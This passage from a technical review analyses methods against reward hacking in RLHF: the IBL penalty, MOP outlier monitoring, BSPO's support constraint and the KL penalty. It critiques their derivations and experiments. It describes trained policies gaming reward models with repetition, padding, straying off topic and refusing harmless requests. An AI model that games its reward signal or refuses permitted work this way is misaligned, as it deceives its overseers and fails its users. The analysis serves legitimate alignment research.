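IBL penalizes each response separately, so opposite deviations don't cancel as they do in AdvPO. Miao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as regularizing the distribution of responses, in contrast to the KL penalty, which constrains individual tokens. IBL doesn't directly penalize a loss of variety. A policy whose responses all fell exactly on μ would have a penalty of zero, while the SFT policy has a penalty of 1.1 per response in the example above.

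### Counting outliers with MOP

The same distance can also be used to monitor training. If the SFT responses' latent vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per latent dimension. That distribution gives each new response a p-value, the chance that an SFT response would lie at least as far from μ. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. The SFT policy's MOP should be about 1%.

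Real latent vectors don't follow a normal distribution exactly. Miao and colleagues bring them closer to one with a filter that keeps only the samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid. Dropping the most unusual SFT responses shrinks the estimated spread, which makes distances look larger. For a single normally distributed number, dropping everything beyond 2 standard deviations would raise the share of SFT responses flagged by the test from 1% to 2.3%. Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that preserves local differences and makes hacked responses stand out more. After these adjustments the p-values are no longer exact probabilities, so the trend in MOP during training is more informative than its level.

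When the researchers trained policies against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low, then rose sharply. With Llama2-7B, using MOP to decide when to stop training produced a policy with a higher win rate than one trained to the end or one trained with a KL penalty. MOP can therefore help a developer decide when to stop, even if the policy trains against a different reward model from the one used to compute the distances. Stopping at a fixed earlier step might have worked too, since quality fell late in those runs. IBL also kept MOP low, but that is weak evidence of better responses, because IBL directly penalizes the distance used to calculate MOP.

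An earlier measure, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), doesn't assume a normal distribution. It groups the trained policy's responses into clusters, then sums the distances from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response, weighted by cluster size. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, treats the outliers CSI detects as early indicators of hacking. They may not be very early, since Miao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their monitoring had some delay and required running the policy on test prompts.

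### The argument that IBL is pessimistic

Miao and colleagues found the penalty through experiments and then derived it from a confidence bound like the one behind AdvPO. They assume a linear reward, r = θᵀh, where h is the latent vector and θ the weights. (InfoRM's decoder is a nonlinear network, so the derivation describes a simplified version.) Their bound uses the same matrix of differences within the labelled pairs as Zhu and colleagues' bound, but as a sum instead of an average:

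Σ_rm = ∑ (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the N pairs, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the latent vectors of the preferred and rejected responses. Multiplying out gives

Σ_rm = ∑ h⁺h⁺ᵀ + ∑ h⁻h⁻ᵀ − ∑ h⁺h⁻ᵀ − ∑ h⁻h⁺ᵀ

The derivation then makes two assumptions:

1. Both responses in every pair are independent draws from the SFT policy. Each of the first two sums is then close to Σ_sft = ∑ hhᵀ, taken over N SFT responses.

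2. The latent vectors average zero. Since h⁺ and h⁻ are independent, the average of h⁺h⁻ᵀ is the product of two zero averages, and the last two sums approximately vanish.

It follows that

Σ_rm ≈ 2 Σ_sft

The SFT outputs can therefore stand in for the labelled pairs in the bound. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that a response could have under any weights within the bound is

θ̂ᵀh − √B √( hᵀ Σ_sft⁻¹ h )

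where θ̂ is the fitted weights and B is the constant from the bound. Replacing h with h − μ inside the square root gives the IBL penalty, with γ in place of √B.

The second assumption is unnecessary. If h⁺ and h⁻ are independent draws with the same mean, the mean cancels in their difference, so the average of (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ is twice the covariance around the mean, whatever that mean is. IBL uses this centered covariance anyway.

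The first assumption causes more trouble, even when the SFT policy wrote both responses, because they answer the same prompt. The prompt's contribution to the latent vectors cancels in h⁺ − h⁻, but it still adds to the spread of SFT outputs across prompts. Suppose a feature has a variance of 3 across prompts and a variance of 1 among answers to the same prompt. Its total variance is 4, so the formula predicts an average squared difference of 8 within pairs, while the true figure is 2. The uncertainty in that direction is then twice as large as the formula implies. InfoRM's bottleneck should reduce this problem, since features that depend only on the prompt do little to predict which answer wins, but it may not remove it completely.

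The derivation also treats two kinds of pessimism as equal. It starts with the weights that are worst for the policy's average response, as AdvPO does, but ends with the worst weights for each response separately. This can only lower the value, so IBL is more cautious than the objective it is derived from.

In the derivation, Σ_sft is a sum, like AdvPO's M_D, but the penalty IBL uses contains a covariance, which is an average. The penalty therefore wouldn't shrink as the number of labels grew unless the developer lowered γ.

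### Who wrote the labelled responses

Miao and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing out that preference datasets typically contain responses from the SFT policy, citing InstructGPT as an example. In their own main experiments, however, they made four SFT policies by fine-tuning Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ShareGPT conversations, and trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

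Anthropic's own models wrote the responses in those pairs, as Bai and colleagues describe. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful response, and in the red-teaming task, where they tried to provoke bad behavior, they picked the more harmful one. Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters:

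| Part of the dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample dialogues with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a preference model choosing the best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

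The public version has matching subsets. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), which used that version to compare training methods, lists one red-teaming subset and three helpfulness subsets (base, rejection and online).

None of the four SFT policies wrote any of the labelled responses. The two responses in a pair sometimes came from different models, and late in the project Anthropic often deployed several RLHF models at once. A third of the comparisons came from the rejection-sampling stage, where a preference model selected the responses, so they differ from ordinary samples from the underlying model. The first assumption therefore fails for this dataset, and Σ_rm ≈ 2Σ_sft has no theoretical support here.

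The mismatch could make the penalty too weak or too strong. Suppose the amount of formatting, on some scale, has a standard deviation of 2 across the outputs of ShareGPT-trained policies but only 0.5 across the Anthropic responses. A response 4 units above average would be at distance 2 by the SFT policy's spread and at distance 8 by the labelled responses' spread. IBL would penalize it only lightly, although the labels contain little evidence about such responses. In a direction where the labelled responses vary more than the SFT outputs, IBL would penalize changes that the labels cover well.

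The two matrices might still happen to be similar. Checking would only require running the labelled pairs through the encoder and comparing Σ_rm with 2Σ_sft, but Miao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The 2024 work by Miao and colleagues did include a simulation that comes closer to the assumption. The SFT policy, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote both responses to each prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. Gold and proxy reward both kept rising with InfoRM, while gold reward fell with an ordinary reward model. But Miao and colleagues had not yet developed IBL, so the simulation doesn't test whether distance from SFT outputs predicts reward error.

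### Does the distance detect error or only change?

The main evidence for IBL is that hacked responses are outliers. Miao and colleagues compared responses before and after reinforcement learning for four models on 15 datasets, and asked GPT-4 which of the later responses were hacked. For every model and dataset, the hacked responses lay much farther from the SFT outputs than the others. This separation depended on the distance metric. In a test with Llama2-7B, the groups overlapped heavily under straight-line distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses.

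The responses that GPT-4 labelled normal mostly fell among the SFT outputs, even though they came from the same trained policies as the others. This counts against the simplest objection, that the distance only measures whether training has changed the policy, because the distance also distinguished between kinds of change.

GPT-4, however, saw the prompt and response without the reward score, and looked for three faults: severe repetition, refusal of a harmless request, and straying far from the question. Its labels therefore do not measure reward error. A repetitive answer would count as hacked even if the reward model correctly gave it a low score. All three faults are also obviously unlike a competent SFT policy's writing, so a measure of unusualness would be expected to find them.

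*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, a 2025 paper from the same group, checked the labels against human judgment. Two experts examined 200 dialogue responses and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. They used the same descriptions of hacking as GPT-4, so their agreement supports GPT-4's reliability in applying the definition but doesn't test the definition. For summaries, GPT-4 couldn't identify hacking precisely, so the researchers used InfoRM outliers as the labels. The experts agreed with those labels on 95% of 200 cases. This is the most direct human evidence that outliers are bad responses, though the experts were looking for faults such as padding and copied text, again without considering the score.

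Bai and colleagues report a less conspicuous failure. Their preference model strongly favored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections over a response that admitted not knowing. Anthropic researchers had written both, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the wrong answer misled the model because the model had trained only on responses from language models. Distance from the labelled pairs might have shown that the wrong answer was unfamiliar. But SFT policies can also write fluent, slightly wrong answers, so such an answer could easily be close to μ, and it has none of the three faults that GPT-4 checked for.

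The same problem arises in research on detecting unusual inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors based on a classifier's internal features find inputs with unusual features, which may differ from inputs that come from a new distribution. The features may not distinguish the two, and the best distance metric depends on the unusual inputs, which the developer doesn't have in advance. IBL requires a further inference because its reference set isn't the data the reward model was trained on. An unusual latent vector has to indicate a departure from the SFT policy's outputs, and that departure has to indicate an error in the reward.

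The embedding may matter as much as the reference set. Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis in an ordinary reward model's embeddings, still using the SFT outputs as the reference, and found that outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. They attribute the difference to InfoRM's more compact latent space and conclude that IBL and MOP work only in that space. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can distort the distances between groups even though it keeps similar points together. A comparison of Mahalanobis distances would have been more convincing.

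If that conclusion is right, IBL is less convenient than it first appears, because a developer with an ordinary reward model still needs preference data to train an InfoRM encoder.

### What the win rates show

Miao and colleagues also compared policies by asking GPT-4 which gave better answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which InfoRM with IBL, using Llama2-7B, won, tied or lost.

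| Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| InfoRM with no penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |

IBL beat the KL penalty by 44 points on helpfulness prompts, but by less than 6 on harmlessness prompts. The pattern was the same for the other three models, with leads of 34 to 46 points on helpfulness and 4 to 6 on harmlessness.

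IBL's large lead over the KL penalty on helpfulness is poor evidence that IBL detects reward errors. InfoRM with no penalty showed no obvious hacking on the helpfulness prompts, and it did nearly as well there as InfoRM with IBL. The lead therefore mostly reflects how much the KL penalty restricted the policy. Each policy answered both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, so a KL penalty strong enough to prevent hacking on the harmlessness prompts may have been too strong for the helpfulness prompts.

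The comparison with no penalty is more informative. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking, adding IBL gave a lead of 15 to 26 points over InfoRM alone across the four models. The penalty helped most where there was hacking to prevent, which we would expect if the distance identifies bad responses. But the KL penalty, which also measures departure from the SFT policy, was almost as effective on these prompts.

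The researchers also tested a setting with less risk of hacking, using two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt instead of equal numbers. Against plain InfoRM, IBL won 26.3%, tied 49.7% and lost 24.0% of comparisons on helpfulness, and won 28.5%, tied 51.7% and lost 19.8% on harmlessness. Even with 1,000 test prompts, the 2.3-point lead on helpfulness would be about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The small difference does suggest that IBL causes little harm when there is not much hacking to prevent.

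None of these comparisons tests the choice of SFT outputs as the reference set. Testing it would require a version of IBL that keeps the same encoder but computes μ and Σ from the Anthropic responses. Because those responses came from different models than the SFT outputs, the two versions could have penalized quite different answers.

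## Staying within the behavior policy's support: the BSPO method

BSPO (Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization) goes back to the labelled pairs as the reference set, but it tests membership rather than distance, by checking whether each token of a response could plausibly have come next in the labelled responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that KL penalties and ensembles also change the rewards of responses that the reward model can judge well. IBL has the same drawback, since even a typical SFT response loses some reward. BSPO aims to leave the rewards of familiar responses unchanged and steer the policy away from unfamiliar ones.

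### A reward model that also predicts tokens

The behavior policy β(a | s) is the probability that a labelled response continues with token a after the text s, meaning the prompt and the response so far. In the red wine example, after "Blot the stain with a clean", β might give "cloth" a probability of 0.6 and "galactic" a probability of 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues define a token as supported if β(a | s) > 0, and a response as supported if all its tokens are.

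Labelled responses often come from several models, so β usually describes a mixture of writers. Dai and colleagues estimate it with ScoreLM, a reward model with two output layers. It keeps the next-token layer that ordinary reward models lose, alongside the one for the score, and its training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − α log β(a | s)

averaged over the labelled data. The first term is the usual preference loss. The second favors accurate prediction of the tokens in the labelled responses, with a weight α of 0.01. At three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, ScoreLM predicted held-out preferences about as well as ordinary reward models. The extra output costs very little memory or computation, because the model already has to process each response to score it.

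However, β reflects more than the labelled pairs. ScoreLM starts from a pretrained language model, so a phrase common on the web may count as supported even if no labelled response contains anything like it. Dai and colleagues rely on this pretraining to get sensible probabilities from limited data. But the labels are the only direct evidence about preferences, so the text that β marks as familiar may include text the reward model can't score reliably.

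### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

Reinforcement learning methods like PPO estimate the value of a partial response. Let Q(s, a) be the average final reward if the policy π writes token a after the text s and then continues as usual. The standard Bellman operator updates this estimate using the values one token later:

T Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π)

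Here s′ is s with a added, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The reward r(s, a) is zero until the last token, where it equals the reward model's score. BSPO uses a modified version, the behavior-supported Bellman operator:

T_β Q(s, a) = T Q(s, a) if β(a | s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise

where Q_min is the lowest value that any token could have.

Suppose "cloth" leads to a reward of 3, and an error in the reward model means "galactic" leads to a reward of 9. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the policy towards "galactic", but BSPO gives "galactic" a value of Q_min = −15 and so pushes the policy towards "cloth". If the policy still writes "galactic" 10% of the time, the text before it has a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−15) = 1.2, ignoring the discount, so the tokens that lead there lose value too. Once the policy stops writing "galactic", the value returns to 3 and the penalty no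 longer affects what the policy does.

Dai and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Applying the operator repeatedly converges to a single set of values, which never exceed the ordinary ones. For a policy that writes only supported tokens, the values of those tokens equal the ordinary ones. If every update chooses the token with the highest value, the policy becomes a supported policy and keeps improving until it is the best supported policy.

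"Best" here means best according to the reward model. The gold reward doesn't appear in the theorems, so if the reward model overrates a supported response, the policy that is optimal in this sense may produce it. The claim that BSPO prevents overoptimization therefore also depends on the reward model being accurate within the support, which only experiments can test.

The practical algorithm also departs from the theory. It uses PPO, which changes the policy gradually, and a critic, a separate model that learns the value of each partial response. The critic's target is set to a minimum value, −15, for any text whose last token has a β of 0.0001 or less. The exact minimum matters little, because training curves were similar for −10, −15, −20 and −25 when the lowest reward was −10.

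The published pseudo-code also departs from the theory in that it can still discourage unsupported tokens, but much less than the operator suggests. The value drops to −15 immediately after an unsupported token, then returns to normal once the policy adds a supported one. PPO judges a token by the change in value it causes plus the later changes, with each further step discounted by a factor λ. If the value goes from 2 to −15 and back to 2, the unsupported token gets −17 + 17λ (again ignoring γ). The theorems correspond to λ = 0, which gives the full penalty of 17. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the penalty is only 0.85, and with λ = 1 it disappears.

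### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past behavior. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues showed in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) that training can fail because it uses estimated values for actions missing from the record, and errors in those estimates spread from step to step. They restricted the policy to actions whose probability under the behavior policy exceeds a threshold, but let it choose freely among them. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, a policy that has to stay close to it will too, but one that only has to stay within its support can pick the best action every time. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Dai and colleagues cite, models the support with an explicit probability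 estimate. *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the same operator that BSPO uses and proved nearly the same theorems. Dai and colleagues don't cite that work, but they appear to be the first to apply the operator to reward models.

There is less evidence for the constraint in RLHF than in offline RL. An offline RL dataset contains the actual reward for each action taken, while labelled pairs contain only comparisons between whole responses. Kumar and colleagues' performance bound also includes a term for errors inside the support, which BSPO's theorems leave out.

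### A threshold in place of zero

Language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so under the formal definition every token would be supported and BSPO would be ordinary PPO. Dai and colleagues describe the threshold of 0.0001 as a guard against modeling errors, but it determines where the support ends.

A threshold on single tokens becomes strict when applied to whole responses. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary, good responses fall below it. The chance that a 300-token response contains at least one is

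1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If such tokens occur independently, the figure is 5% for a 50-token response and 39% for a 500-token one. Longer responses are therefore more likely to count as unsupported, even when the writing is just as ordinary.

Whether a word passes the threshold also depends on how many good continuations there are. If 20,000 names are equally likely to come next, each has a probability of 0.00005 and none is supported. In another context, a clearly wrong word with a probability of 0.0002 is supported.

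Mao and colleagues avoided a threshold for a related reason. Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold requires an extremely precise estimate, and the probabilities of rare actions are the hardest to estimate. Language models have an advantage over the robot controllers in that research because they output a probability for every possible token. But after the first few words, hardly any text in a preference dataset occurs twice, so ScoreLM has to infer from other contexts and from pretraining whether a token would follow once in 10,000 times.

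Some unsupported tokens may also come from the sampling settings rather than from anything the policy has learned. Dai and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the policy's distribution. If one token is nearly certain at temperature 1 and another has a probability of 0.0001, the rare token becomes more than four times as likely at 1.2.

In an ablation, BSPO worked well with thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ but improved more slowly with 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Dai and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 10⁻³ excludes acceptable tokens and one of 10⁻⁷ lets in unfamiliar ones. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is less convincing because letting in more unfamiliar tokens should make BSPO behave more like ordinary PPO, whose gold reward fell. If gold reward only rose more slowly at 10⁻⁷, some other part of the training may also have been limiting overoptimization,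 possibly the KL penalty included in the pseudo-code.

### Reward accuracy inside and outside the support

Dai and colleagues tested BSPO in a simulation where the labelled pairs and the starting policy came from largely different sources. They trained a Llama3-8B gold model on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs for training the proxies. The three proxies were based on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), TinyLlama (1.1 billion) and Sheared Llama (2.7 billion). The policy was Alpaca-7B.

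To check whether support predicts reward error, they collected responses generated during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They then measured how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response. The table gives the percentage agreement in three runs with different random seeds.

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
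|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91 | 58.10 |
| 2 | 71.56 | 62.25 |
| 3 | 74.81 | 59.01 |

The proxy was 9 to 18 points less accurate on unsupported responses, where it did only modestly better than chance (50%). On supported responses, it was about as accurate as on held-out labelled pairs. This is stronger evidence than AdvPO or IBL has for its reference set, because every response had a gold score and the support test separated more reliable proxy scores from less reliable ones. AdvPO's correlations probably describe averages over training, and the test of IBL's distance used labels of visible faults instead of reward error.

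The gap may still have other causes. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, so more of them came from late in the run. By then, the proxy presumably scored almost every new response above the initial model's, so its accuracy was close to the share of new responses that the gold model also preferred. Overoptimization lowers that share whatever its cause. Length could also explain the gap, because PPO's responses grew towards the length limit and longer responses are more likely to contain an unsupported token. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of similar length from the same training step would address both problems.

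With their data, Dai and colleagues could also have calculated each response's log ratio to Alpaca-7B, the quantity behind the KL penalty, and checked whether it predicted the proxy's mistakes better or worse than support did.

### Gold reward and the KL penalty

They compared BSPO with five other methods, all using ScoreLM's scores:

- PPO with no penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- Constrained PPO, which keeps the proxy reward below the level at which earlier runs began to overoptimize
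- an ensemble of four reward models that uses the lowest score
- an ensemble of four reward models that subtracts a penalty when they disagree

With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and ended higher than any other method's, while most of the others overoptimized. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward continued to change. A policy can therefore get worse while its proxy reward stays constant, so watching the proxy reward isn't enough to detect overoptimization.

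BSPO also kept the number of unsupported tokens per response low, while the number rose sharply in the runs that overoptimized. BSPO's low count mainly confirms that the penalty worked, since the method directly discourages those tokens. The rise in the other runs is more informative because nothing in their training referred to β, although longer responses would also contain more unsupported tokens.

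The comparison with the KL penalty is the most relevant to the choice of reference set. Dai and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial policy. BSPO's gold reward kept rising at large divergences, while the KL-penalized policies began to overoptimize at smaller ones. So at the same divergence from the initial policy, quality can be rising or falling, depending on how the responses changed.

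BSPO gives the policy much more freedom among supported tokens than the KL penalty does. If a token has a probability of 0.0002 under both β and the starting policy, and the trained policy always writes it, BSPO applies no penalty because 0.0002 is above the threshold. The log ratio in the KL penalty is ln 5,000, or about 8.5 nats. The experiment suggests that some of this freedom is useful, but the reference set and the type of penalty both changed, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

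Dai and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback labels. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies at steps 79 and 158. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each policy beat the initial model.

| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble using the lowest score | 53.2 | 51.8 |
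| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

At step 158, BSPO also beat PPO on 63.1% of prompts and the ensemble on about 57%. Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 252 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 3 points. BSPO's lead over the initial model is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its lead over the ensemble is less certain. The baselines in this test did not include a KL penalty. GPT-4 provided the original labels, so GPT-4o may share some of their biases.

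BSPO's gold reward kept rising in two further simulations, one with 15% of the labels wrong and the other with only 20,000 labelled pairs from AlpacaFarm.

### Supported tokens in unfamiliar responses

Because BSPO checks support one token at a time, a response can pass even if nothing like it appears in the labelled pairs. Suppose labelled responses have a 70% chance of ending after any given sentence. The chance of continuing is then 30%, far above the threshold, so starting another sentence is always supported. But the probability of continuing 40 times in a row is about 10⁻²¹. Such a response has the runaway length that Gao and colleagues describe. BSPO does not sum log β over the whole response, which would reveal the problem.

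In the experiments, BSPO's responses stayed at a moderate length while PPO's approached the length limit. The support test may have prevented longer responses indirectly, by penalizing the unusual tokens that came with them, but it can't guarantee the same result with another reward model.

BSPO also wouldn't stop a policy from opening every reply with "Okay", because the word is supported there.

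β also becomes less meaningful after an unusual beginning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) defines unfamiliar actions only for familiar states. In language generation, the state is the whole text so far, and BSPO applies its test no matter how unusual that text is. If the policy answers the red wine question with a long guide, the first heading might be unsupported because the labelled answers have none. But language models pick up patterns from the preceding text, so after one heading, ScoreLM will probably assign higher probability to later ones. A guide unlike any labelled answer might then contain only one unsupported token.

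Unfamiliar prompts raise the same issue from the start. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may have no familiar response to such a prompt and leave the problem to future work. ScoreLM would still give some tokens a high probability, so a fluent answer could count as supported even though no labeler had compared answers to any similar question.

BSPO can also be too strict, because it gives an unsupported token the minimum value whether the resulting response is bad or merely new. In offline reinforcement learning, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) separates unsupported actions into harmful ones, which get the minimum value, and beneficial ones, which get a value based on the best supported action plus a bonus. Adapting this to RLHF would require a way to recognize good unfamiliar responses. The reward model's scores are a poor guide there, since the model agreed with the gold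 model only 58 to 62% of the time.

### An independent test with mixed results

Ono and colleagues also implemented BSPO themselves for the same comparison as AdvPO, trying thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Their baseline was Dr.GRPO with a KL penalty. The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers.

| Dataset and model | Dr.GRPO with a KL penalty | BSPO |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 40.4 |
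| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 78.3 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 63.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 43.8 |

On TL;DR, BSPO did much better than the baseline with the two smaller models and much worse with the two larger ones. Its 78.3% with Qwen2.5 1.5B was the best of any method in that setting. On AlpacaFarm, BSPO did slightly better than the baseline, but reinforcement learning with it still made the policy worse than the initial SFT policy, which won 37.8% and 47.9%.

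The results for the smaller TL;DR models are the most reliable, because they average three runs and the researchers had tuned the baseline's KL penalty. The other four BSPO results come from single runs, but a deficit of 27 points with Qwen2.5 3B is still hard to dismiss. The baseline did so well there that there was probably little overoptimization for BSPO to prevent, and excluding tokens may have kept the policy from producing better summaries. BSPO's training steps also took 25 to 32% longer than the baseline's, though less time than AdvPO's.

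The SFT policy had written both responses in every labelled pair, so β was essentially an estimate of the SFT policy, which was also the reference for the KL penalty. This comparison therefore comes closer than Dai and colleagues' to testing membership against distance with the same reference set, and neither approach was consistently better.

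## The KL penalty as a distance from the starting policy

AdvPO and BSPO both include a KL penalty alongside their own penalties, while Miao and colleagues tested IBL as a substitute for one. Like IBL, the KL penalty uses the SFT policy's outputs as its reference set, but it measures departure in token probabilities instead of embeddings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason for the KL penalty, which is that a reward model trained on samples from the starting policy should stay accurate while the trained policy stays close to that starting policy. As in the red wine example, this reasoning fails if other models wrote the labelled pairs.

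### What an overrated response costs

With a KL penalty of strength λ, training maximizes the average of r − λ log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation, which spreads the penalty across the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end. The best possible policy has a simple formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

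where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to r = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z and substitute this into the objective:

average of [ r − λ log(π/π₀) ] = λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a training method for image generators, compare two outputs under this formula:

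π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / λ )

The result depends only on the starting policy's probabilities and the reward model's scores. The amount of evidence behind each score doesn't enter.

Suppose that λ = 0.05 and that every response deserves a reward of 0, but the reward model gives one kind a reward of 1. The starting policy writes that kind with probability 10⁻⁸. If the trained policy always writes it, the log ratio is ln 10⁸, or about 18.4, and the penalty is 0.05 × 18.4 = 0.92, which leaves a net gain of 0.08. The optimal policy gives the overrated kind a weight of 10⁻⁸ × e²⁰ ≈ 4.9, against 1 for everything else combined, so it writes that kind 83% of the time.

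Suppose another kind of response is equally rare but really is 1 point better, and labelers compared thousands of examples of it. In the same situation, its penalty would also be 0.92, and the optimal policy would also write it 83% of the time. Raising λ to 0.1 would cut the frequency of either response to about 0.02%. No value of λ allows the good response while blocking the bad one.

The example uses kinds of response because almost every individual long response is rare. If each token has probability 0.5, a 100-token response has probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The penalty mainly reflects how much more often the policy writes a certain kind of response than the starting policy does.

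In some experiments the penalty made little difference to overoptimization. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a language model that scored its answers, with KL strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Every policy hacked the reward about as badly as one trained with no penalty, as judged by a stronger model. The training scores ran from 0 to 9, so if training used them unscaled, a gain of 3 points would offset the penalty for a divergence of 30 nats even at the highest strength. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward.

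### The policy behind the data

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argue that the policy should stay close to the data, and that the usual KL term only approximates this. They start from a constraint on the divergence from π_D, the behavior policy that produced the dataset, which leads to a penalty of λ log(π/π_D). They consider π_D impossible to obtain, because the responses might come from the SFT policy, a stronger model such as GPT-4, or people. They therefore substitute the SFT policy, which has at least learned from part of the data. (Dai and colleagues later estimated a behavior policy directly for BSPO.)

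The substitution can even change the sign of the penalty. Suppose a poor response has a probability of 0.001 under the SFT policy, 0.0001 under the current policy and 10⁻⁸ under π_D. If training samples it, the log ratio to the SFT policy is ln 0.1, or −2.3, which gives the response a bonus of 0.12 at λ = 0.05. The log ratio to π_D is 9.2, which would give it a penalty of 0.46. Zhai and colleagues warn that the usual KL term can become weak or negative like this, and that the problem gets worse if the reward model also overrates the response.

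A negative value on one sample isn't a mistake in itself. The average over the policy's responses can't be negative, and the bonus only raises the response's probability back towards its SFT level. If the probability rises above that level, the bonus becomes a penalty. A more serious problem is that neither the bonus nor the penalty depends on whether the reward model was trained on similar responses.

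Zhai and colleagues keep the KL term and subtract a separate measure of uncertainty, u:

r(x, y) − λ₁ log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) − λ₂ u(x, y)

Here u is the standard deviation of the scores from an ensemble of reward models. To save memory, the members share one language model and differ only in small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters. Zhai and colleagues attribute the KL term to the fine-tuning stage and the uncertainty term to the reward-modelling stage. In practice they square the log ratio, so their KL term is never negative.

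In a simulation on TL;DR, training on the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimization, and adding the uncertainty penalty removed it. But the SFT policy and the reward model were trained on random portions of the same dataset, so the SFT policy probably approximated π_D well. The experiment shows that an uncertainty penalty can help even then, but it doesn't test the mismatch that motivates the theory. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also make scores too conservative for good responses close to the data.

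### When staying close keeps the reward accurate

Let μ be the distribution of the labelled responses, and suppose the reward model's squared error is small on average over μ. Its average over the trained policy's responses is

average over π of error² = average over μ of (π/μ) · error²

If π/μ never exceeds some number C, the average squared error under π is at most C times the average under μ. This is what coverage means in the theory of reinforcement learning. The ratio has two factors:

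π/μ = (π/π₀) × (π₀/μ)

The KL penalty restricts only π/π₀. The other factor, π₀/μ, is already fixed when reinforcement learning begins. In the red wine example, if long guides make up half of the SFT policy's answers but only one in a million labelled answers, π₀/μ is 500,000 for guides. The reward model could be badly wrong about them even if the KL divergence is zero.

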